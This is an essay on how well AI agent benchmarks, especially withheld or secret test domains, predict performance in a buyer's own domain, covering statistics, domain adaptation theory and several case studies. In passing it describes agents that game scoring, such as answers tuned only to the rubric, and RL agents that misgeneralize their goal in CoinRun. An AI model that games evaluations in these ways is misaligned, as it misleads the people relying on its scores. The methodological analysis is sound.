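Moritz Hardt, a coauthor of both *Leaderboard Incentives* and the study of the 56 models, considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine. One fix he and his colleagues propose, nearly the opposite of secrecy, is to give every model the same training for the test task before scoring it, because nobody can reliably detect or prevent such training. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

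Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and every Pythia model did no better than chance. Afterwards, none of the three families was better than the others at a given amount of computation. The apparent progress since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks of language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, math and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed.

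Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the training and 88% of the time after it.

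The lower figure is a reason for caution about relying on a withheld domain. Without equal preparation, a model's rank in one domain was only a moderate guide to its rank in another, and even the two math benchmarks agreed with a τ of 0.55. Some of this disagreement probably comes from targeted preparation for well-known benchmarks, which keeping the domain secret would prevent. The rest would remain, because secrecy doesn't equalize the preparation developers happen to have done already.

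*Leaderboard Incentives* also gives a theoretical reason to prefer equal preparation. Under mild conditions, if the designer tunes every model before testing it, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks models by underlying quality. Extra preparation helps a developer less when every rival will get the same training anyway.

If fine-tuning on 600,000 math problems lets an old model catch up with a new one, the new model's advantage was something a model can learn from practice. That advantage still matters to a customer who uses both models without further training, because the new one gives better answers. Testing models after equal preparation measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential. They want it to complement ordinary testing, which remains the way to find out whether a model is ready to use.

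The method also has practical limits. Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and most of their benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so it is uncertain whether agents that work through many steps would show the same agreement. Computing time may be less of an obstacle. Selen Erkan, of the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a light version that leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten vectors, placed before the input as a learned prompt, for 80 steps. This takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters.

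A withheld domain supports a claim of generality, namely that a finished system can do work its developer had no particular reason to prepare for. Equal preparation supports a claim about which model will be best once the customer has trained it further. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard that uses this second method under the name *train-before-test*, is therefore recommended for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data. An insurer with a large archive of settled claims and engineers who can use it should look at such a ranking. But an insurer that will run the agent as delivered would learn little from it, because the ranked models have had training that its own agent will never get.

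A tester can also combine the two remedies, as IARPA did in its surprise-language test. The tester could reveal a secret field of office work to all suppliers at once and give them the same practice material and short time to prepare. The result would show how well each supplier's agent adapts to a new field.

### Exchangeable domains and the Ben-David bound

Even a fair payroll score is evidence about performance on claims only if the two domains are exchangeable. They can be exchangeable without being similar. If a tester listed a hundred kinds of office work, including claims, and drew one at random for the test, the insurer would have no reason before seeing the results to expect a higher score in the chosen domain than in claims. The chosen domain could still be much easier or harder than claims, and a single draw doesn't show how much difficulty varies across domains.

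Testers rarely draw domains this way. They need tasks with answers that a program can check, and payroll suits them because every payslip has a correct total. But two experienced adjusters may judge the same disputed injury claim differently. If tasks that are easy to score are also easier to do, scores from withheld domains will be systematically too high for customers whose work is hard to score. Adding more domains of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias.

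Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far performance in one domain can limit the error in another. Their theory concerns classifiers, programs that assign one of two labels to each case. Let *h* be a classifier that approves or rejects requests, let *S* be the source domain, where the tester has measured its error rate ε_S(*h*), and let *T* be the target domain, where the customer wants to use it. For every *h* in a set of classifiers *H*,

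$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The bound applies however the developer produced *h*, so *S* can be a withheld test domain as well as a training domain.

The middle term is half the divergence between the domains:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = \sup_{h_1,h_2 \in H} \left| \Pr_{x \sim S}[h_1(x) \ne h_2(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim T}[h_1(x) \ne h_2(x)] \right|.$$

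The supremum is, roughly, the largest value that any pair of classifiers in *H* can produce. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 5% of payroll cases but on 40% of insurance cases. Both could score very well on payroll, but at least one must be wrong in many of the insurance cases where they disagree. Half the divergence is then at least 0.35, the difference between the two disagreement rates.

The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest total error that any single classifier in *H* can achieve across both domains:

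$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \left[ \epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h') \right].$$

The lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on two domains is large if the domains reward conflicting behavior. If a missing signature should always stop a payment in payroll but rarely matters in claims, and the classifier can't tell payroll forms from claims forms, no single rule will work in both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's conclusion that there is then no hope of finding a good classifier for the target domain by training only on the source domain.

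If the error on payroll is 10%, half the divergence is 0.35 and the joint error is 0.05, the bound is 50%. The insurer would know only that the classifier gets at most half of its claims wrong. The true error might still be 10%, since the bound describes the worst case.

The insurer would also have trouble finding these numbers. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that the divergence is hard to estimate because it involves a supremum, here over every possible pair of classifiers. (That paper defines the divergence as half as large, so it writes the bound without the one half.) Researchers therefore approximate the divergence. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes training a discriminator, a program that tries to tell which domain a case comes from. If it can't, the domains are close. But almost any program can tell a payslip from an insurance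 claim, whether or not the differences affect how well an agent handles them.

Choosing a different *H* doesn't solve this. A large neural network can distinguish the domains and follow different rules in each, so a set of such networks may have a small joint error. The same flexibility lets two networks agree on every payslip and disagree on every claim. Half the divergence then approaches 1, and the bound only limits the error rate to about 100%.

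Estimating the joint error requires correct answers from both the withheld domain and the insurer's. An insurer with enough settled claims to estimate it could test the agent on those claims instead. The theory also covers only single decisions with one correct label, while a claims agent takes many steps. It is still useful here because it shows that a low error in the withheld domain is only one of three conditions the insurer needs, and that keeping the domain secret does not help meet the other two.

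### Agents trained for unknown domains

An experiment from January 2026 gives some reason to doubt that one can judge exchangeability by eye and pick a withheld domain that resembles insurance claims. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which training environments best prepare an agent for test domains that its developers don't know in advance. They used four text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (an online store), SciWorld (a science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid).

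They started with a language model of 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because it almost never succeeded in SciWorld, they first trained it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then gave it reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, in one environment at a time and tested it in all four. The table gives the success rates in percent:

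| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Surface similarity did not determine how well training transferred to SciWorld. In both ALFWorld and SciWorld, the agent moves between rooms and handles objects, yet training on ALFWorld led to the lowest SciWorld success rate of the three, at 10.0%, compared with 13.0% for a box puzzle and 13.8% for an online store. All three were below the 18.0% that the model achieved without any of this training. Training in one environment lowered success in every other environment in the table.

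Two other properties fitted the results better. Liu and colleagues measured the amount of information in each state by the average number of characters the agent had to read, and the difficulty of planning by the average number of steps per attempt. Sokoban and SciWorld, which preserved the most ability elsewhere, were high or fairly high on both. But four environments are very few for such a conclusion, and ALFWorld's average of 42.0 steps is hardly different from SciWorld's 43.5. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive."

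A second experiment gives more direct evidence for the role of information. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training attempts without changing the tasks. For example, they placed a monitor with a shopping page in an ALFWorld room. For agents trained from the starting point in the table, total success in the other three environments rose by 6% to 33%, depending on the training environment. However, the Sokoban-trained agent still scored only 13.0% in SciWorld.

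These experiments measure whether training carries over, but the table is also relevant to the insurer's question of whether a test score carries over. The Sokoban-trained agent succeeded in 34% of WebShop tasks, 20% of ALFWorld tasks and 13% of SciWorld tasks, though its reinforcement learning included none of the three. A tester who had withheld WebShop would have reported a success rate more than twice the agent's rate in SciWorld.

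Whether an agent has trained on a domain before can matter too. Liu and colleagues repeated the WebShop training on an earlier version of the model, which hadn't seen the demonstrations. Its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8%, while that of the version whose earlier training had included ALFWorld fell from 21.9% to 17.0%. The pattern was reversed in Sokoban, which had not been part of that earlier training. The version without demonstrations stayed at about 13%, while the other fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Two domains might therefore be exchangeable for one agent but not for another, and a tester who can't inspect the training data won't know which case applies.

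### Test conditions and conditions of use

The fifth premise can fail even when the domain is exactly right. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, presents all the questions about a novel at once, right after the text. Kapoor and colleagues point out that readers would normally ask their questions one at a time, so a system that takes in the whole novel would have to process it again for each question. They compared this approach with retrieval, which looks up only relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under the benchmark's conditions, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came one at a time. A company that chose by the benchmark would badly underestimate the savings from retrieval.

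Mismatched conditions can also make a system look worse than it is. Most agent benchmarks allow no human help, but an insurer might have a clerk approve every large payment and correct obvious mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from zero to over 86%.

This premise is easier to repair than exchangeability, because the tester can observe and copy most of the conditions of use. The insurer can supply its own harness, let a clerk approve payments during the test, and require success on repeated attempts if it needs consistency. This is harder in a secret domain, because a harness built for claims may have no way to open a payroll file. If the tester uses a general harness instead, the insurer no longer learns how its own system performs.

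### When the buyer needs one known domain

Withheld domains are a sensible way to test a developer's claim that its agent is general, because that claim covers many fields, including some that nobody has thought of yet. The insurer needs to know only that the agent settles insurance claims correctly. For that purpose, training the agent on insurance claims is legitimate, and a good supplier should do it, just as an employer would want a new adjuster to have studied insurance.

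The best way to test the narrower claim is to run the agent on a secret sample of the insurer's own past insurance claims, in the insurer's own harness. The insurer then doesn't have to assume that payroll resembles insurance or estimate a divergence. This test also makes many scoring tricks less effective. For example, if the sample is representative and the insurer has checked the correct settlements, an agent that denies every doubtful claim will score well only to the extent that denial is usually right in such cases. The insurer can also run the agent on each claim eight times and measure how often all eight attempts succeed, whereas a payroll test gives that figure only for payroll.

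Zhang and colleagues have three reservations about choosing a model by a benchmark close to one's own use. Benchmarks meant to measure the same skill often rank models differently, no benchmark captures every detail of an application, and companies often adapt a model before they use it. These are good reasons for the insurer to distrust a public insurance benchmark, but they apply much less to a sample of its own claims, which comes from the application itself. If the insurer plans to adapt the agent, it can prepare the candidates equally by adapting each one with the same older claims, then test them on newer ones.

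A score from a withheld domain is more useful when the insurer lacks relevant cases of its own. A company about to offer a new kind of policy has no past claims to test on, and one that expects its work to change every few months may care more about how an agent handles unfamiliar tasks. Even then, this score should supplement a test on the claims the insurer does have.

A test in the training domain and a test in a withheld domain can favor different agents. Liu and colleagues trained agents in ALFWorld with and without step-by-step reasoning, starting from the version of the model that hadn't seen the demonstrations. The agent without reasoning did slightly better at the household chores, with 77% success against 73%. In WebShop, which neither agent had practiced during this training, the agent without reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 15% for the one that reasoned.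 The agent that reasoned is clearly the better choice for general use, but someone who needed only the chores would have picked the slightly worse agent by relying on the WebShop score.

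## When the withheld set is too narrow

A single withheld domain can't show how much an agent's success varies between domains, so a careful tester will use several. But testers tend to describe the size of a withheld test by its number of tasks, which can be large even when the test covers very few domains. If the claims agent completes 900 of 1,000 withheld payroll tasks, the insurer has a good estimate of how well it does payroll but still knows almost nothing about how much worse it might do in other domains.

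Suppose the tester uses 100 secret tasks, 25 in each of four domains, and the agent completes 70 of them. The standard error of a score is roughly its typical distance from the true value. The usual formula, which assumes the tasks are independent, gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. But the tasks aren't independent evidence about the agent's work in general, because an agent that misreads payslips will fail many of the 25 payroll tasks for that same reason.

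The correct formula has one term for the luck of which domains the tester picked and another for the luck of which tasks:

$$\text{variance of the mean score} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}.$$

*D* is the number of domains and *N* is the total number of tasks, split equally among the domains. The between-domain variance, σ_b², measures how much the agent's true success rate varies across domains. The within-domain variance, σ_w², measures how much results vary among tasks in the same domain. Adding tasks reduces only the second term.

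If the between-domain standard deviation is 15 points, success rates of 55% and 85% are both ordinary. For pass/fail tasks with an average of 70%, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.15² = 0.0225 is between domains and the remaining 0.1875 is within them. With 100 tasks in four domains, the standard error is √(0.0225/4 + 0.1875/100), or 8.7 points. This is nearly twice the 4.6 points given by the usual formula, which is right only if every task comes from a different domain. With 20 domains of five tasks each, the standard error is 5.5 points. Writing 10,000 tasks for the same four domains reduces it only to 7.5 points, which is still worse than 100 tasks in 20 domains.

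These figures concern the agent's average across all domains, but the insurer wants to know about one new domain. The success rate there has a 15-point spread around the average, and the average is also uncertain. Together, these come to about 17 points with four test domains and 16 points with 20. The agent's success rate on claims could therefore easily be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. Testing more domains improves the estimates of the average and the spread, but it doesn't make the spread smaller.

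Survey statisticians express the same correction as a "design effect", the factor by which grouping increases the variance. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. In the example, ρ is 0.0225/0.21, or about 0.11. With 25 tasks per domain, the factor is 3.6, so the 100 tasks give as much precision as about 28 independent ones. With five tasks per domain, they give as much as 70. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies this kind of correction to benchmarks whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage.

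The tester has to estimate the between-domain spread from the test itself, and four domains give only a very rough estimate. If the agent's success rates in four domains have a standard deviation of 15 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 8 points to more than 40, at 95% confidence and assuming a normal distribution. With 20 domains, the range is 11 to 22 points. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for grouping are too small with fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favors a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. That is probably better for a small test, but with four domains the result will depend heavily on the tester's prior assumptions about the spread.

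### When every tested domain passes

The insurer may care less about the average than about how often the agent turns out to be useless in a new field. Suppose it counts a domain as a failure if the agent's true success rate there is below 60%, and the agent passes in every domain the tester tried. If a share *q* of all domains are failures, a random sample of *D* domains misses every one of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*D*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the share of failing domains:

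$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/D}.$$

If an agent passes in every withheld domain, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all domains where it would fail is 53% with four domains and 14% with 20. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 domains. An agent that passes in all four could therefore still fail in half of all domains, and testing it on more tasks within those four doesn't lower the limit.

The number of tasks in each domain still matters for deciding whether the agent passes that domain. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will appear to reach 60% about a fifth of the time with 25 tasks, by completing at least 15, and half the time with five tasks, by completing at least three. The 14% limit assumes that the tester classified all 20 domains correctly, and five tasks per domain are far too few to ensure that.

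### The assumption of random sampling

The standard errors and the upper limit both assume that the tester drew the domains at random from all those the conclusion is about, which would make the untested domains exchangeable with the tested ones. But testers prefer work that is easy to score, and they choose fields in which they know experts or can get data, and software they can simulate. They may also drop a domain in which every agent fails, because it doesn't help to rank them. Domains with different names can also involve nearly the same work. A test of payroll, invoices, expense reports and tax forms counts as four domains, but an agent that is good with tables of numbers might do well in all four.

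Hand-picked domains can be a problem even in a broad and carefully built benchmark. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents can work out the equations behind simulated scientific systems. It uses private seeds to generate 80 systems in 20 domains, such as ecology and mechanics, and scores each agent on how well its equations predict experiments it hasn't seen. GPT-6 Astra solved the most, 48 of 80. But the researchers chose the 20 domains and wrote a generator for each. They also kept a system only if someone who knew the form of its equations could recover the rest from feasible experiments. This makes the test fair because every system can be solved, but scientists studying nature have no such guarantee. Astra's 60% success rate therefore applies to solvable systems from these 20 domains.

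*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that adding domains to a test doesn't by itself show how the result extends to other domains. Success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning is equally consistent with the system being generally capable and with it being good at just those four things. These two explanations differ only about untested domains, so an evaluator needs separate evidence to extend the result. Drawing the test domains at random from a defined list would provide that evidence for the domains on the list.

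### AA-Briefcase and its four scenarios

Influential tests can be narrow in this way. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index v5.0.1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of them, AA-Briefcase v1.1, is a test of office work that is private except for a small sample. It makes up 15% of the index, and no other evaluation counts for more, but its 91 tasks come from only four scenarios, each a simulated business project that lasts several weeks.

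Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase by comparing models' work in pairs and computing Elo ratings, like those of chess players, rather than success rates, so the percentages in the worked example don't apply to it. Only the counts of tasks and scenarios carry over. For AA-Briefcase and four other tests, the table shows the standard error, in percentage points, that a success-rate test with the same counts would have. It assumes the example's 70% average and 15-point spread, groups of equal size and one attempt per task.

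| Test | Tasks | Groups | Usual formula | Correct formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 4 scenarios | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 6 business domains | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 10 professional domains | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| AA-AnalystAgent | 80 | 14 domains | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Unsatz | 80 | 20 domains | 5.1 | 5.9 |

AutomationBench-AA, a private test of workflows in business software, is by far the most precise test by the usual formula, but the correct formula shows that its 657 tasks in six domains give no more precision than the 80 tasks of AA-AnalystAgent, a private test of data analysis in 14 domains. AA-AnalystAgent isn't part of the index, and GDP.pdf, which tests work with long documents, has only a third of AA-Briefcase's weight in it.

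The real spread surely differs from test to test. The six domains of AutomationBench-AA share many of the same applications, so an agent's success may vary less among them than the table assumes. Tasks within an AA-Briefcase scenario share files and context, which probably makes their results more alike. Artificial Analysis limits one source of this similarity by running every task separately and supplying standard files for later weeks, so an agent's early mistake doesn't carry over into later tasks. The small number of scenarios is understandable, because each is a long project designed by industry experts, with thousands of input files, and forty of them would be very expensive. But four projects are too few to give much assurance that the ranking of models would be the same on a fifth, however detailed the comparison on those four.

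### A model that led in four unseen rooms

In one example from research on household robots, a result from one set of unseen places didn't extend to another. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows instructions such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. Developers train their models on 108 rooms and check them on 821 instructions in four unseen validation rooms. The final test has 1,529 instructions in eight other unseen rooms. The correct action sequences for the final test are secret, and a server scores the submissions.

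Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, built a model called VAM that looks in several directions before each step and matches every possible action to the view it belongs to. They used the four validation rooms to choose among versions of the model. Success there rose from 4.7% for the basic version to 13.8% for the final one, which put it ahead of two earlier models of the same type. (Other models did better still by first exploring a room and making a map.) Then they submitted VAM to the final test:

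| Model | Four unseen validation rooms | Eight unseen test rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VAM | 13.8% | 8.57% |
| ABP | 12.55% | 15.43% |
| LWIT | 9.70% | 8.37% |

In Kim and colleagues' results, VAM came second on the final test, barely ahead of LWIT and far behind ABP, although they write that it did worse than the earlier models. They suspect they had fitted its design to the look of the four validation rooms.

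With 821 instructions, the usual formula gives VAM's validation score a standard error of 1.2 points, which would not have suggested the later drop of more than five. But the drop may have other explanations. Success rates varied by about 3% when Kim and colleagues retrained the same kind of model from a different random start, so VAM's 1.25-point lead over ABP was weak evidence to begin with. VAM also fell further behind ABP in rooms used in training, from two points on the validation instructions to nine on the test instructions, which unfamiliar rooms can't explain.

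A room is much smaller than a domain, and every room involves the same kinds of chores, but the same arithmetic applies. *AtomTree* (2026) still uses this design, reporting results on the same 821 and 1,529 instructions. *EnactOpt* (2026), which improves an agent's harness step by step, uses only 30 validation tasks on the related benchmark ALFWorld but spreads them over 20 rooms. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the standard error would be 8.6 points for the 30 tasks in 20 rooms and 7.7 points for 821 tasks in four rooms, so *EnactOpt* would get nearly the same precision with less than 4% as many tasks.

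### New levels from the same generator

In video games, a program can generate as many withheld levels as the tester wants. For *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI researchers trained nine agents on CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one trained on an unlimited supply. The researchers then tested all nine on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels had overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained even with 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

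Withheld levels are a good way to catch agents that have memorized their training levels. In the game CoinRun, however, the withheld levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and it always put the coin at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the normal game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right. Similarly, agents trained on a maze game with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

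No number of withheld levels from the original generator could have revealed this, because running to the right and going for the coin earn the same score on all of them. In the variance formula, *N* was practically unlimited and *D* was 1. A looser test with the moved coin could also have missed it, because running into the coin by accident can look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a normally trained agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

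Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A little of the right variety helped more than thousands of additional levels. But the tester has to know what to vary, and the coin's position is obvious only in hindsight. The private environments of ARC-AGI-3 differ from one another far more than CoinRun levels do, but they all belong to a single genre of game, so they can't reveal whether a system relies on something the whole genre has in common.

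Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered values in the memory of old Atari games to create more than 200 variations, most of which make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball. Agents had learned to watch the paddle to locate the ball, and they did worse when the opponent stood still.

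Delfosse and colleagues compared agents and people on one variation each of 15 games. The people weren't professional gamers and had practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes. (The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another.) On average, the people did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents in this comparison, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

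Delfosse and colleagues deliberately picked variations on which most agents did worse and people should not, so the 10 out of 15 doesn't estimate how often a change to a game defeats an agent. IMPALA's score also fell on a broader set of about 30 variations, though on average it stayed above the level of expert human players. Each of these agents also learned one game from scratch. A language model with broad training is less likely to depend on one accidental feature, so the game agents' failure rates don't apply to the claims agent.

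### Crash tests on the driver's side

Car crash testing shows what can happen when developers improve a product for a test that covers only part of its use. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2016, manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

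For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches farther into the passenger compartment than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

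The manufacturers knew about the driver-side test and prepared for it, but this wasn't gaming, because drivers were safer as a result. IIHS had even encouraged them to start with that side if doing so let them improve more cars quickly. But it would have been a mistake to assume that the rating also applied to front-seat passengers. Inspecting the cars didn't reliably show whether passengers were as well protected either, since in two of the cars that looked the same on both sides, the structure was pushed much further into the cabin on the passenger's side.

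Seven cars are a small sample, and some of the differences were within the normal variation between crash tests. Good performance on one side also sometimes carries over to the other. When IIHS spot-checked two models in an older test that uses 40% of the car's width, they did about equally well on both sides. IIHS's explanation is that many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side. Nobody else ran the narrower test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to make the cars symmetrical.

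IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side test. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) reports that nearly every car tested by then earned a good rating on both sides. The narrow test had been useful for the part of the car it covered, since the same study found that drivers of cars with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. Since 2024, IIHS has combined the two sides into one rating (IIHS, *About our tests*).

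### The cost of more domains

The most direct remedy is to use more domains with fewer tasks in each. How far to go depends on the cost of a new domain, for which the tester has to find experts, build or license software and check that the scoring works. Let *c_D* be the cost of setting up a domain and *c_T* the cost of one task. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when the number of tasks per domain is about

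$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_D}{c_T} \cdot \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In the worked example, the variance ratio is 8.3. If setting up a domain costs as much as 20 tasks, the best choice is about 13 tasks per domain. The original design, with 25 tasks per domain, would be best only if setting up a domain cost as much as 75 tasks.

Spreading the same budget over more domains doesn't help much, however. If setting up a domain costs as much as 20 tasks, then four domains with 25 tasks each cost as much as 180 tasks. The same budget would buy five domains with 16 tasks each, which lowers the standard error only from 8.7 to 8.3 points. To reach 5.5 points, the tester needs about 12 domains with 13 tasks each, which cost as much as 396 tasks, more than twice the budget.

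Widening the withheld set is much cheaper when the domains already exist. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed results from nine public agent benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service, programming and scientific work. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably such tests rank models when the ranking is meant to hold for other benchmarks and harnesses of the same sort. Their formula has the same structure as the one for the mean score, with a term that shrinks only as the number of benchmarks grows. With the same total number of tasks, one benchmark gave a reliability of about 0.44 and all nine together gave 0.75. Running everything cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

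These projections come from a statistical model, leave out the cost of building a benchmark, and concern only rankings. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Pooling can therefore help an insurer choosing between two agents more than one that needs to know whether an agent gets 90% of its cases right. Pooling a few benchmarks may also not be enough. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran a similar analysis of a handful of models with four safety benchmarks and four harnesses. It estimated a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to distinguish a useless ranking from a good one. Differences in how models did on particular benchmarks made up about 59% of the variance, though the small number of models also widened the interval.

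### A sampling frame and results by domain

More domains help only if they represent the work the conclusion is about. Readers can check this if the tester publishes a sampling frame (a list of all the domains that could have been chosen) and the method for choosing among them. For a test of office work, the tester might list 200 kinds of work, divide them into groups such as finance, law and customer service, and draw a few from each group at random. The insurer can then see whether claims handling was on the list. If it wasn't, the standard error doesn't cover it.

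A random draw will also pick inconvenient domains. If it picks disputed injury claims, for example, and the tester quietly replaces them with something easier to score, the sample is no longer random. Reporting how many drawn domains the tester gave up on, and why, takes almost no effort and would help readers judge how far to trust the result.

Testers should also report how much success varied by domain. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes an agent with an overall score of 43.1% that succeeded on 61.3% of tasks in social forums but only 14.6% of those in content management. It proposes reporting the variance across categories next to the average. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) also relate success to features of each task. They compare two self-driving cars with the same success rate. One has trouble only on winding roads in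 thick fog, while the other occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. The first car is easier to use safely because its failures are predictable, as are those of a claims agent that always fails on the same kind of claim.

Reporting a result for each domain conflicts with the advice to use few tasks per domain. With five tasks, the standard error for a single domain is about 20 points, so an agent that completes one of five may just have been unlucky. A tester can reduce this problem by moving each domain's result toward the overall average. In the worked example, a result from five tasks gets a weight of about three-eighths and the average gets the rest, so one success in five becomes an estimate of 51%. That estimate is sensible, but an insurer that needs a firm answer about one domain still has to pay for more tasks in it.

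Reporting results by domain also reveals which domains the test contains, so a tester who wants to reuse them may prefer to publish the results under labels such as "Domain 7". Readers can then see how much the agent's success varies across domains, but the insurer can't tell whether the domain with the worst result is the one most like its own.

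## What public documentation gives away about a secret test

Labels such as "Domain 7" keep a domain secret only if nothing else the tester publishes reveals it. Testers have good reasons to publish a lot, since nobody can interpret a score without knowing roughly what the test involved and how it was scored. But many of these details also help developers prepare. The table shows how a developer could use the documentation of a secret test on insurance claims.

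| What the tester publishes | Example | What a developer can prepare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Each claim is a scanned form, and the answer is a dollar amount | Practice with scanned forms and dollar amounts |
| Sample tasks | Five claims with their correct settlements | Thousands of imitations |
| Scoring rubric | The amount counts, but the explanation doesn't | Answers that satisfy the rubric and neglect everything else |
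| Harness code | The software through which the agent opens a claim | A working copy of the test environment, and an agent tuned to its tools and limits |
| Task generator | The program that makes up the claims | Unlimited practice claims of the same kind as the secret ones |
| Source material | The claims come from published court rulings | Training on the rulings, which contain the outcomes |

### The documentation of Artificial Analysis's private tests

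Artificial Analysis's methodology page shows how much a careful tester can give away about a private test. The company keeps AA-AnalystAgent's 80 questions, answers and source files secret to limit contamination. But it publishes the full instructions for the agent and the grader, the code of its Stirrup harness, the versions of the software libraries the agent can use, and the name of the model that grades the answers. It also lists all five question types, such as filtering a table and adding up the result, and names eight of the 14 domains, including government appropriations, hydrology and project schedules.

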